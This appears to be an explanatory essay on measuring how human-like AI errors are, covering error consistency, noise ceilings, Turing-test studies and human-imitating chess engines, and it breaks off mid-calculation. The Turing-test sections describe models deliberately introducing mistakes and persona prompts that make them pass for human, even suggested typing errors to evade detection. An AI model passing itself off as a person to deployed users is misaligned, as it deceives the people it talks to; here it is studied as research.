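# Whether AI systems can reproduce human mistakes, and why imitating people may lag behind outperforming them

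## What it means for a machine to make human mistakes

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a task as well as people without doing it the same way. Suppose two pupils, Anna and Ben, both score 80% on a test of 100 questions, but Anna's twenty mistakes are all on fractions and Ben's are all on word problems. Their equal scores show equal capability, which is how well someone or something does a task, judged by correct answers, games won or work finished. If Ben were a machine, his score would not show his human-likeness, which is how closely a system's behaviour, including its errors, matches what people do in the same situation.

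Machines have overtaken people at chess and at recognising objects in clear photographs. Whether they can also reproduce human mistakes is a separate question, and partly a practical one. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) lists some uses for a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) that behaves as people do. Psychiatrists could train on simulated patients, teachers could try out a curriculum on simulated pupils, and governments could gauge the response to a policy before adopting it. A model that always gave the correct answer would be a poor substitute for the people in any of these cases.

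### Levels of matching

The least demanding way to match people is to have the same error rate. Any system that starts out worse than people and ends up better must pass through the human error rate, whatever mistakes it makes, so having the same rate is weak evidence that a system is like people.

A stricter standard is that a machine must miss the same questions people miss. Exam boards know from field trials which questions pupils find hard, and *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such records from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two halves of the American SAT. The study treats more than 20 language models as a class of candidates and calculates how hard each question was for them from their right and wrong answers. Questions that were hard for students were often trivial for the models. The models also estimated each question's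 difficulty for students after seeing the question and its solution. Those estimates correlated with the real difficulty at only 0.28 on average (1 would be a perfect match in ranking), and the difficulty calculated from the models' own answers matched the students' even less closely.

Psychologists often make a coarser version of this comparison by sorting items into types and looking for a known effect. In an n-back task, for example, participants see a series of items and report when one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. A lure is an item that matches one at the wrong distance. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 language models on text versions of 13 such tasks. Like people, the models made more errors on lures than on control items. But they also raised far more false alarms than people did on items that repeated nothing, so their overall pattern of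 errors was not human even though they showed the human lure effect.

Two respondents can also miss the same question but give different wrong answers. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu and Bikakis, 2024) proposes a measure called misclassification agreement, which is how often two respondents choose the same wrong answer on items they both get wrong. Multiple-choice exams suit this kind of test because the popular wrong options tend to reflect real misconceptions. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 four-option questions with records of what students had chosen. When a model saw all four options and chose a wrong letter, it picked the most popular wrong option among students between 49% and 59% of the time, depending on the model. Random guessing among the three wrong options would match that option 33% of the time.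 When the researchers instead scored the text of each option separately, the range fell to between 39% and 44%.

The remaining levels concern variation between people. Suppose half of a population answers 0 to some question and half answers 100. A model that always answers 50 gets the average right but matches no one's answer. To match the population, it must also reproduce the spread of answers. A model could do that and still predict individuals badly, for example by assigning each person's answer to someone else. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, scored 20 models at both the population and individual levels, using economic games and personality questionnaires, and found that doing well at one level did not guarantee doing well at the other. General-purpose models came closer to the population's average but understated how much people differ. Models specially trained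 on behavioural data preserved more of the diversity but were often worse at predicting individuals. A claim that a machine "behaves like people" is therefore unclear unless the level is specified.

### Agreement beyond chance

For the question of whether two respondents miss the same items, the usual measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced to compare human and machine vision. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two raters agree. The calculation ignores which answer each respondent gave and keeps only whether it was right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. Some of that agreement is bound to arise by chance, since two strong pupils will both be right on most questions even if their weaknesses are unrelated. If their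 accuracies are p1 and p2, the agreement to expect from chance is

expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

and error consistency is the share of the remaining room that the two respondents fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two respondents with 80% accuracy, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Kappa is 0 if they agree on 68 of 100 questions, and 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69, if they agree on 90. The table shows other cases, each on a test of 100 questions.

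| Accuracies | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80%, overlap at chance level | 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 80% and 80%, fifteen shared mistakes | 75 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 80% and 80%, no shared mistakes (Anna and Ben) | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| 80% and 98%, greatest possible overlap | 80 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.788 | 0.15 |
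| 80% and 100% | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two respondents are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce their level of agreement. For example, Ben and Anna would have a kappa of 0.69 if Ben copied 69% of his answers from Anna's paper.

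The last two rows of the table show why kappa is hard to interpret when a machine is much more accurate than people. A system that scores 98% makes two mistakes in 100 trials. Even if people make both of them too, kappa cannot rise above 0.15. If the system makes no mistakes, kappa is always 0, or undefined if people make none either. Some of a strong system's apparently unhuman behaviour may therefore only reflect its higher accuracy. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time, which removes this distortion. They also found that kappa is noisy. In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and much of the earlier literature reported no intervals.

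Two respondents can also have a high kappa without thinking alike. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy. They give the example of sorting programs, which can return identical lists by following quite different procedures.

### Scoring a model's probabilities

Error consistency can only be measured on questions with right answers, which many psychology experiments don't have. For example, a participant may choose between a sure prize and a gamble, and either choice is legitimate. For these experiments, researchers use log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a model gave to the responses people made. It is usually reported as a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

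Suppose that 70% of people take the gamble. A model that gives the gamble a probability of 70% loses 0.36 nats when a person takes it and 1.20 nats when a person declines, for an average of 0.61. A model that gives it 99% loses almost nothing when a person takes it but 4.61 nats when a person declines, for an average of 1.39. Both models rate the gamble as the more likely choice, so a count of correct predictions would score both at 70%. But the overconfident model does worse than one that gives each choice 50%, which would lose 0.69 nats. Log-likelihood suits the study of human error because it penalises models that give too little probability to the minority response.

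Binz and colleagues apply the score to each response in transcripts of whole experimental sessions. In one example, a participant judging whether strings of letters are English words wrongly rejects "seaplane". A model scores well on that response only if it gave the mistake a reasonable probability beforehand.

### The noise ceiling

The 0.61 nats in the gambling example is also the best average a model can achieve when given only the group's preference, because it cannot predict which people will do what. Most measures of human-likeness have a similar limit, called the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach given that people differ from one another and each person's choices vary from one occasion to the next.

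A model's raw score can be very misleading without an estimate of the ceiling, the highest score it could be expected to reach given the noise in people's ratings. *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (2024) compares models with people's ratings of odours, and its appendix estimates the ceiling by correlating each participant's ratings with the group average. That correlation was 0.28 in one dataset and 0.70 in another. A model that scored 0.25 would have almost no room to improve on the first dataset, where the ratings are noisier, but a lot of room on the second.

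Estimates of the ceiling are uncertain. The estimate is slightly too high if the group average includes the participant's own answers, and too low if it leaves them out. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports both, as upper and lower bounds. For brain recordings, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) examined four common estimation methods in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* and found that existing methods underestimate the true ceiling in various settings. If estimates for behaviour are also too low, a model "at the ceiling" may still have room to improve.

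Some researchers instead use the level of agreement between pairs of people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) did this for object recognition in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* and found no model that came near that level. It is a reasonable practical target but not a strict maximum, because a model that captured a group's consensus could agree with each member more than the members agree with one another.

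### Base models and post-training

With language models, it also matters which stage of training a researcher tests. A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text. People wrote most of that text, misconceptions included, so predicting it well probably requires giving some probability to human mistakes. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, or into a reasoning model that works through problems step by step towards a correct answer. This training favours the answers people ought to give, and Binz and colleagues found that it nearly always made a model worse at predicting people's actual answers. Because the familiar chatbots have all been post-trained, an experiment on a chatbot alone cannot show whether an unhuman pattern comes from language modelling itself or from post-training.

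### Four claims about the lag

The idea that machines surpass people before they can imitate them combines four claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

The claim about order is that, in a given domain, machines outperform people before they reproduce human errors. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) describes the situation we would then expect, in which a system matches or beats people on average but can still be told apart from them, because both may mislabel a picture but in different ways. Testing the claim requires knowing, for each domain, when machines overtook people and when their errors came as close to human errors as the noise ceiling allows. A domain in which good imitation came first would count against the claim.

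A stronger claim is that the gap widens as capability grows. The evidence for this is mixed. Hou and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently closer to people, but this does not show that they move further away. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen model missed 1,781 questions and chose the students' most common wrong answer in 52% of them, while the largest missed 435 and did so in 59%. The larger model's mistakes were therefore slightly more like the students', although the questions it still missed may simply have had a more tempting wrong option. On the task of estimating difficulty for students, Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.24 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for the newer GPT-5. When the measure is kappa, a widening gap can also result from unequal accuracies.

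Imitation might also lag because it is inherently harder than outperforming people. An arithmetic question has one right answer, whereas imitating people means reproducing a range of wrong answers whose probabilities vary with the person answering. Capability may even get in the way, as Li and colleagues concluded from models that struggled to set aside what they knew when told to act as weak students. The main alternative explanation is neglect, since developers mostly train models to give correct answers and human-likeness may lag because little work has gone into it. The most direct test is to train a model on human responses and see how much it improves. Huang and colleagues did this with varied behavioural data and improved both the individual predictions and the match to the population, which suggests that neglect accounts for at least part of the lag.

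The claim about measurement is that human-likeness is a poor measure of general intelligence, meaning competence across the broad range of intellectual work that people do. The best-known challenge to this claim is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests on six tasks, including image captioning, word association and conversation, with 1,126 human judges and language models up to the generation of GPT-3.5. Success at passing for human correlated only minimally with standard performance scores for the same kinds of task. They concluded that imitation needs its own test because the usual benchmarks do not capture it. This supports the claim only in part, because those benchmarks are also narrow. A weak correlation with them leaves open whether imitating people across many tasks at once would be a sign of something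 more general.

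## Passing for a person in conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) based what is now called the Turing test on a three-player game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then imagined a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as with the man. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he thought too unclear to be worth discussing.

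### Turing's wrong sum

Turing illustrated the game with a few sample answers. The witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness answers 105621 after about 30 seconds. The witness then solves a chess problem, finding the checkmate in 15 seconds.

The correct sum is 105721. Anyone who forgets to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds will get 105621, so a person could easily make this mistake. Turing did not comment on it. IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* argues that such a brilliant mathematician is unlikely to have left it there by accident. It could still be a slip or a misprint, but a later passage in Turing's paper suggests that he meant it.

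That passage deals with the objection that machines cannot make mistakes. Turing took this to mean that an interrogator could expose a machine by setting it arithmetic, because no person would be so accurate. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He added that a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake. For example, an answer of 12 to the sum above would give the machine away as surely as an instant correct answer.

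Turing expected machines to become capable before they could imitate people. His machine can already add, but to pass for a person it also needs some knowledge of the mistakes people make when they add.

Programmers of early chatbots had the opposite problem of hiding real weaknesses. Some chose a character whose supposed limitations would excuse the program's own. PARRY, which Zhang and colleagues list among the early attempts, played a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot reported in June 2014 to be the first to pass Turing's test, played a 13-year-old boy writing in his second language. According to IEEE Spectrum, critics objected that people attributed the program's faulty grammar and patchy knowledge to the boy's immaturity. These faults came from the program's own weakness, so Goostman's success is poor evidence about whether a capable machine can make human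 mistakes.

### The three-party test

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, kept the five-minute limit when they tested large language models. They began with a simpler two-player game. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge chatted with one partner, either a person or a program, and said whether the partner was human. Judges said yes to real people in only 67% of chats, to OpenAI's GPT-4 in 54%, and to ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%.

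The two researchers then returned to Turing's three-party format in a study that first circulated in 2025 and has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and, for a second experiment, 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each participant to be a judge or a human witness. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at once for five minutes on a split screen, knowing that one of them was a program. The judge then chose which one seemed human, rated their confidence and explained the choice.

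The main models were GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and Llama-3.1-405B from Meta. Each played under two prompts. One told the model little more than that it was taking part in a Turing test. The other, a persona prompt, told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used its slang. ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, served as baselines. A later replication with 205 new participants extended the chats to fifteen minutes and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.

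| System | Persona prompt | Minutes | Judges chose the program as human | Judges were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 | 36% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | yes | 5 | 56% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | no | 5 | 38% | 62% |
| ELIZA | baseline | 5 | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | baseline | 5 | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 | 59% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | yes | 15 | 56% | 44% |
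| ELIZA | baseline | 15 | 17% | 83% |

Judges correctly identified GPT-4.5 and Llama less than 70% of the time even when the models were given no persona, which meets the threshold in Turing's forecast. The two baselines did not meet that threshold.

A stricter standard is that judges should be unable to tell the program from the person. If a program wrote exactly as people do, judges could only guess, and they would choose it as the human half the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that Llama's 56% was statistically indistinguishable from the score of the people it played against, while GPT-4.5's 73% was significantly higher than theirs. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never outperform people on this test, so the best possible score is 50%, although GPT-4.5's result is usually described as a triumph. Anyone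 who knew about the judges' preference could reverse their verdicts and identify GPT-4.5 correctly 73% of the time. The persona moved the model from 14 points below the ideal score to 23 points above it. It made GPT-4.5 fit the judges' idea of a person better than real people did, but this is not the same as making it resemble real people.

### What the persona changed

The persona prompt added no knowledge or skill to the models. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 36% of the time without the prompt and 73% of the time with it, though its parameters were the same. Bergen's explanation, quoted by UC San Diego, is that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that takes. Even a model told it was in a Turing test did not adopt the right manner until a person described it in the prompt.

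Manner mattered so much partly because most judges made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. According to Dolan, they tended to decide a witness was human if it made small typing errors, didn't know about some topic, or answered directly without sounding too formal. Unprompted chatbots tend to do the opposite, because their developers train them to be correct, knowledgeable and polite. Bergen concluded that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, rather than by displaying knowledge.

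This resembles Turing's proposal but is easier. His interrogator sets a sum, and the machine must find a wrong answer that a person might give. A judge who asks about someone's weekend has no right answer to check against, so almost any believable lapse will pass. The judge can't know whether introverted young people make that lapse, or how often.

The persona result suggests that, at least in casual chat, models fall short mostly because of the default assistant manner they acquire in post-training, not because sounding human is inherently difficult. If they had been unable to write like people, a paragraph of instructions could hardly have helped them so much.

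### Longer chats and harder judges

The fifteen-minute replication gives little evidence that longer conversations help judges identify the machine. Llama scored 56% in both the five-minute and fifteen-minute tests, and judges still chose GPT-5 as the human more often than the actual person. GPT-5's 59% is closer to the ideal of 50% than GPT-4.5's 73%, but the participants and the length of the chats also changed, so the cause is unclear.

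Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, also tested whether length matters. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to simulate online discussions among several users, and asked people to identify the real discussion. People succeeded 61% of the time, and less often when the simulation was generated with Llama than with GPT-4o. The researchers had expected longer discussions to be easier to identify but found no significant effect.

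What judges are allowed to do may matter more than how long they have. In the conversation part of their tests, Zhang and colleagues first showed judges finished transcripts, in which two speakers had each written up to fifteen messages on set topics such as films and sports. They measured detectability, the average of the rates at which judges correctly identified people and machines, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectability was only 0.57, although the six models were weak by later standards. Judges took BlenderBot, an early chatbot, for human in 67% of its appearances in conversations between two machines, compared with 64% for people talking to each other. The other two language tasks gave similar results, with 0.57 for image captions and 0.53 for word association, in which a participant answers a cue word with the first word that comes to mind.

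The same team then ran a live version in which judges put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judges told the two apart every time, even though some could ask only one question. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the judges were now trying to identify the machine and could ask about personal matters such as age and family. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an invented personal profile to draw on, but it expressed human values and emotions poorly.

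The three-party test was also live and let judges choose their own questions, yet newer models with a persona fooled them. Models have therefore improved at this form of imitation since GPT-3.5. But the judges were students and paid online participants. The students did slightly better, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about details of campus life. An adversarial Turing test, whose judges are informed and try hard to expose the machine, would be harder to pass. Dolan still lists expert and trained judges as possibilities for future research.

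### Comparing the text instead of asking judges

When a judge cannot tell a machine from a person, either the machine's messages do not differ from the person's or the judge has missed the difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these two possibilities. They collected written answers to questions about what a character thinks or means in short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. They kept only correct answers, so that judges could not use faulty reasoning to tell the writers apart. Each of 3,824 people saw one story with two answers, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Half had to pick out the person's answer and half the model's.

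The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to twelve features of the text, such as its length, punctuation and typing errors. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93% accuracy, so GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones but still almost always distinguishable.

People noticed much less of the difference. Zhao and colleagues measured their sensitivity on a scale where 0 means guessing, and an unbiased judge is right about 69% of the time at 1 and about 84% at 2. When people looked for the machine's answer, their sensitivity fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. When they looked for the human answer, it fell from 1.10 to 0.27, which is close to guessing. GPT-5 was a far better judge, with a sensitivity of about 2 on both tasks.

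Judges mistook GPT-5 for a person partly because they relied on an outdated clue. GPT-4's answers were longer than human ones, and judges rightly treated length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's and differed mainly in having denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, but judges still relied on length. Judges who often used chatbots were better at spotting GPT-5's answers. A model can therefore pass because its judges are used to an older generation of models.

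Zhao and colleagues did not ask the models to imitate anyone, so their figures may overstate how easy it would be to detect a model that was trying to pass for a person. Using a persona prompt to tell the model to make a few typing errors might remove one of the main remaining clues.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to imitate particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit by writing one-sentence replies to real posts. They then used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort texts, to try to distinguish these replies from ones that people had written. An accuracy of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

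When the models had only a description of the user's interests and style, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to detect:

- Ten examples of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
- Relevant earlier posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
- Further training on replies from the platform had mixed effects and made some models easier to detect.
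- Generating 20 replies and keeping the one that a second classifier rated most human usually took off another 5 to 10 points.

After all this, the classifier still identified machine replies with 70% to 80% accuracy. Emotional tone and toxicity (how rude or hostile a reply was) remained among the most reliable clues. Average word length became the strongest clue once the models learned to use hashtags and emojis as people do.

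The description of the user made almost no difference here, whereas the persona made a very large difference in the three-party test. The two results are compatible. Jones and Bergen's persona gave the model a manner that human judges associate with people, while a classifier learns from thousands of examples whatever distinguishes the two sets of text, including differences in word length too small for anyone to notice in a chat. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so the type of judge may not be the whole explanation.

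### Size, training and meaning

Pagan and colleagues also found that base models were harder to detect than models trained to follow instructions. Binz and colleagues' finding about post-training concerned people's choices, and this result extends it to their writing style.

Their claim that larger models are no more human-like has weaker support. Eight of the nine models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The only larger one was Llama 3.1 70B, which did no better than the 8-billion-parameter version. None of the nine was among the leading models of its time. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5's answers were closer to people's than GPT-4's, although those models differ in much more than size.

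Pagan and colleagues describe a trade-off between sounding human and keeping the meaning as perhaps their most important finding. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content, then scored how similar the model's list was to the one for the real user's reply, with 1 meaning the same content. The prompts and training that made replies hardest to detect also lowered the typical score, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. Picking the reply closest in meaning to the real one from 20 candidates raised the scores to 0.36 and 0.32, but did not consistently make replies harder to detect.

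These results are weaker evidence of a conflict than they first appear. The most human-sounding candidate was also the closest in meaning in about 5% to 10% of cases, and picking at random would give 5%. If the two goals conflicted, the same candidate should win on both less often than chance, so the figures suggest that the goals are largely unrelated. The scores also lack a noise ceiling. Two people who reply to the same post will usually say different things, and Pagan and colleagues do not report how similar such replies are. A score of 0.2 may be poor, or about what one stranger would achieve when guessing another's reply.

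Still, the distinction between style and content is useful, because a model can write like a typical X user without saying what a given user would have said. A government that used simulated citizens to test the response to a policy would need the content to be right, and a convincing style could hide errors in it.

### What five minutes can test

A judge in a Turing test sees too little of the witness to check, at most levels of matching, whether it behaves like a person or only gives a good impression of one. Measuring error consistency takes hundreds of questions with correct answers, far more than fit into a five-minute chat. A witness that makes one plausible arithmetic mistake may pass, even if its mistakes over a whole exam would be nothing like a person's.

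A judge who meets a system only once also can't tell whether it reproduces the variation between people. GPT-4.5 could play the same introverted young person in every chat and still win most of them, even though a real population is much more varied. Zhao and colleagues' statistical model and Pagan and colleagues' classifier were harder to fool partly because they compared many machine texts with many human ones, so habits too slight to notice in one message became obvious across hundreds.

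The judges in the three-party test also did not know the person the model was pretending to be, since that person did not exist. Pagan and colleagues came closer to testing the imitation of specific individuals, but the models' replies were only loosely similar to what the users had written. A pass after five or even fifteen minutes is good evidence that a model can keep up the manner of a plausible stranger in front of untrained judges. By 2025, this limited form of imitation had largely caught up with capability, provided that someone told the model what kind of stranger to be.

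## Chess programs that play like people

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue became the first machine to win a match against a reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs that try to play like ordinary people came much later. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to Maia, which appeared in 2020. Chess therefore gives unusually clear dates for the claim that imitating people lags behind outperforming them. It also provides an excellent record of human mistakes, because websites store every move their users play and a modern engine (a program built to win) can judge how bad each move was.

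### Weakening a strong engine

Engines beat amateurs so easily that programmers have long looked for ways to weaken them. A traditional engine such as Stockfish works through the possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best one. Programmers usually weaken it by limiting how far ahead it searches. The chess website Lichess offers eight versions of an engine with different limits, so most people can find one that gives them an even game.

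An even game shows only that the engine and the player are about equally strong. A limited search covers every legal move up to its limit, including moves no person would consider, but nothing beyond that limit. An engine that searches two moves ahead will not leave its queen where the opponent can take it for free, as beginners often do. Yet it may fall into a familiar four-move trap that a club player would recognise at a glance.

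Adding random errors to a strong engine doesn't make it play like a person. Suppose 20% of players in some position lose a piece by grabbing a tempting pawn, and a programmer tries to copy them by making the engine play a random legal move 20% of the time. With 20 legal moves available, the engine would grab the pawn only 1% of the time, and most of its other errors would be moves that hardly anyone plays. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) quotes a surveyed player who praised its program for making human mistakes, in contrast to the "absurd mistakes" of Stockfish at its lowest level.

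Chess players had suspected for years that weakening a chess program does not make it play like a weaker person, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found no earlier measurements of this. They tested 15 versions of Stockfish with different search limits on positions from real games, and measured each version's move-matching accuracy, which is how often its first choice was the move the person played. Accuracy ranged from 33% to 41%. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and one of the strongest versions was the best predictor of even fairly weak players.

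This is probably because people at every level try to find good moves and often succeed, so a better engine agrees with them more often. Stronger versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, also matched human moves more often. Leela learns by playing against itself, starting from random moves, so researchers can get weaker versions by taking copies from early in its training. The weakest version they tested matched at most 26% of moves and the strongest 46%, and none was much better at predicting one level of player than another.

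On this measure, engines became more human-like as they became stronger, which counts against the claim that the gap widens with capability. But much of the agreement is on good moves, so we can learn little from it about whether a strong engine's rare errors resemble human ones.

### How Maia learns from human games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia by changing what an AlphaZero-style network learns. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses both to guide a tree search, which explores promising lines of play. It plays many games against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves the search rated best. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

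Maia has the same kind of network, but the researchers trained it on positions from Lichess games to predict the move the person played next, good or bad. They grouped players by rating, a number that goes up when a player wins and down when they lose. The average on Lichess was 1525, and a player rated 200 points above their opponent can expect to win about 75% of the time. The researchers made nine bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and trained a separate model for each on 12 million games between players in that band.

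Maia predicts the legal move to which it assigns the highest probability, without a tree search. Adding a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search favoured strong moves that the players had not found. Giving Maia the last six moves by each side, as well as the current position, raised accuracy by about 3 points.

The test used games from December 2019, leaving out the first few moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. Maia's highest accuracy at predicting human moves was 52.9%, compared with 46.0% for Leela and 41.1% for Stockfish. Each Maia model did best on players near its own rating band, usually one band higher. The worst result came from using the model for the 1900s to predict players in the 1100s, and even that was 46%, as high as either engine scored at any level.

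These peaks show that Maia learned what is typical of a particular level, not only what good moves look like. Still, the levels have a lot in common. The models for players rated in the 1100s and 1900s chose the same move in 65% of positions, more often than any Maia model matched any engine.

### Maia-2, Maia-3 and Otter

Nine separate models can give an inconsistent picture of how people improve. They might predict that players in one rating band will find the right move, players in the next band up will blunder, and players in the band above that will find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single model that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the original models.

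Maia-2 was also more accurate, at 53.25% on the December 2019 games against 51.39% for the best single Maia model. Maia-2 had far more training data, so Tang and colleagues trained a version on Maia's original data. From that version's score, they attributed 73% of the improvement to the model's design and 27% to the extra data.

Allie, a program by Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, instead treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. They tested it on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Allie matched the human player's move in 55.7% of positions without search and 55.9% with it, while Maia matched 51.6%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, matched 53.7% when given the preceding moves as text.

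Monroe and colleagues tested Maia-3, which appeared in May 2026, on the same positions, and it scored 57.1%. Its design, called Chessformer, represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns how they relate on a given board, for example which squares a rook could reach. When the researchers trained the same design for playing strength, it added more than 100 rating points to Leela. This better way of representing the board improved either imitation or winning, depending on what the network was trained to do.

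The three Maia models had no information about the clock. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, August 2026) presents a model of the same name that uses the time remaining and the last 20 moves. The model scored 55.23% on 1.1 million positions from rapid games, which allow each player roughly ten minutes. A version without the clock scored 52.85%, and one with neither the clock nor the earlier moves scored 47.61%.

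Tarun Kumar S concludes that ignoring earlier moves was the main weakness of previous models. Including those moves does seem to help, since Maia and Maia-3 also improved with them, but the size of Otter's gain is doubtful. Maia-2 ignores earlier moves, yet its published score is more than 5 points higher than that of the Otter version without them. The full version's advantage was also largest, at 12.6 points, in the first five moves of the game, when earlier moves can almost be worked out from the board. The version without earlier moves may have been poor at using the information on the board.

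### Which scores can be compared

The table groups the published scores by test set. Only scores in the same row are directly comparable.

| Test positions | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| December 2019 games, average over three skill groups | Stockfish 40.4%, Leela 44.5%, Maia 51.4%, Maia-2 53.3% |
| Blitz games from 2022 | Maia 51.6%, Maia-2 52.0%, GPT-3.5 53.7%, Allie 55.9%, Maia-3 57.1% |
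| Rapid games from February 2025, opening moves included | Otter 55.2% |
| Bullet, blitz and rapid games from May 2026 | Maia-3 55.5%, a clock-aware model 56.8% |

Otter's paper claims an improvement of about 2 points over Maia-2, but it takes Maia-2's score from the earlier publication. The two models were tested on different positions from different years, and only Otter's test included opening moves. Maia-2's lead over Maia also varied by test, from 1.9 points on the 2019 games to only 0.4 on the blitz games. Maia-2 was trained on rapid games, which are slower than blitz, and this may explain part of the difference.

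The last row comes from *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026), which retested Maia-3 on newer games. Maia-3 scored 57.5% on blitz positions chosen by its developers' rules. Adding opening moves and positions where a player was short of time lowered the score to 57.0%. Also including rapid games and bullet games, in which players have only a minute or so, lowered it to 55.5%. The choice of positions changed Maia-3's score by 2 points, about as much as the gap between its published score and Otter's, so we cannot tell which of the two predicts people better.

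The noise ceiling for these scores is also unknown. Tang and colleagues say only that it is far below 100%. It could be estimated from positions that many players have faced, but without an estimate it is unclear how much Maia-3's 57% could improve.

### Why the favourite move hides blunders

Tarun Kumar S reports that blunders are "systematically underpredicted" by Otter, and calls this a limitation of all earlier models of human chess. The paper attributes this to Otter learning to predict the most common move at each skill level. Blunders are rare, so they supposedly receive little weight in training, and the model favours sensible moves.

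A simple example shows the flaw in this explanation. Suppose that in some position players choose a sound move 60% of the time, one blunder 25% of the time and another 15%. A program that has learned these probabilities perfectly, but always plays the most common move, will match 60% of human moves there and never blunder.

The program could instead sample, which means choosing each move as often as people do. It would then blunder 40% of the time, just like the players. Its choice would match a given player's when both chose the sound move or both made the same blunder:

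0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445

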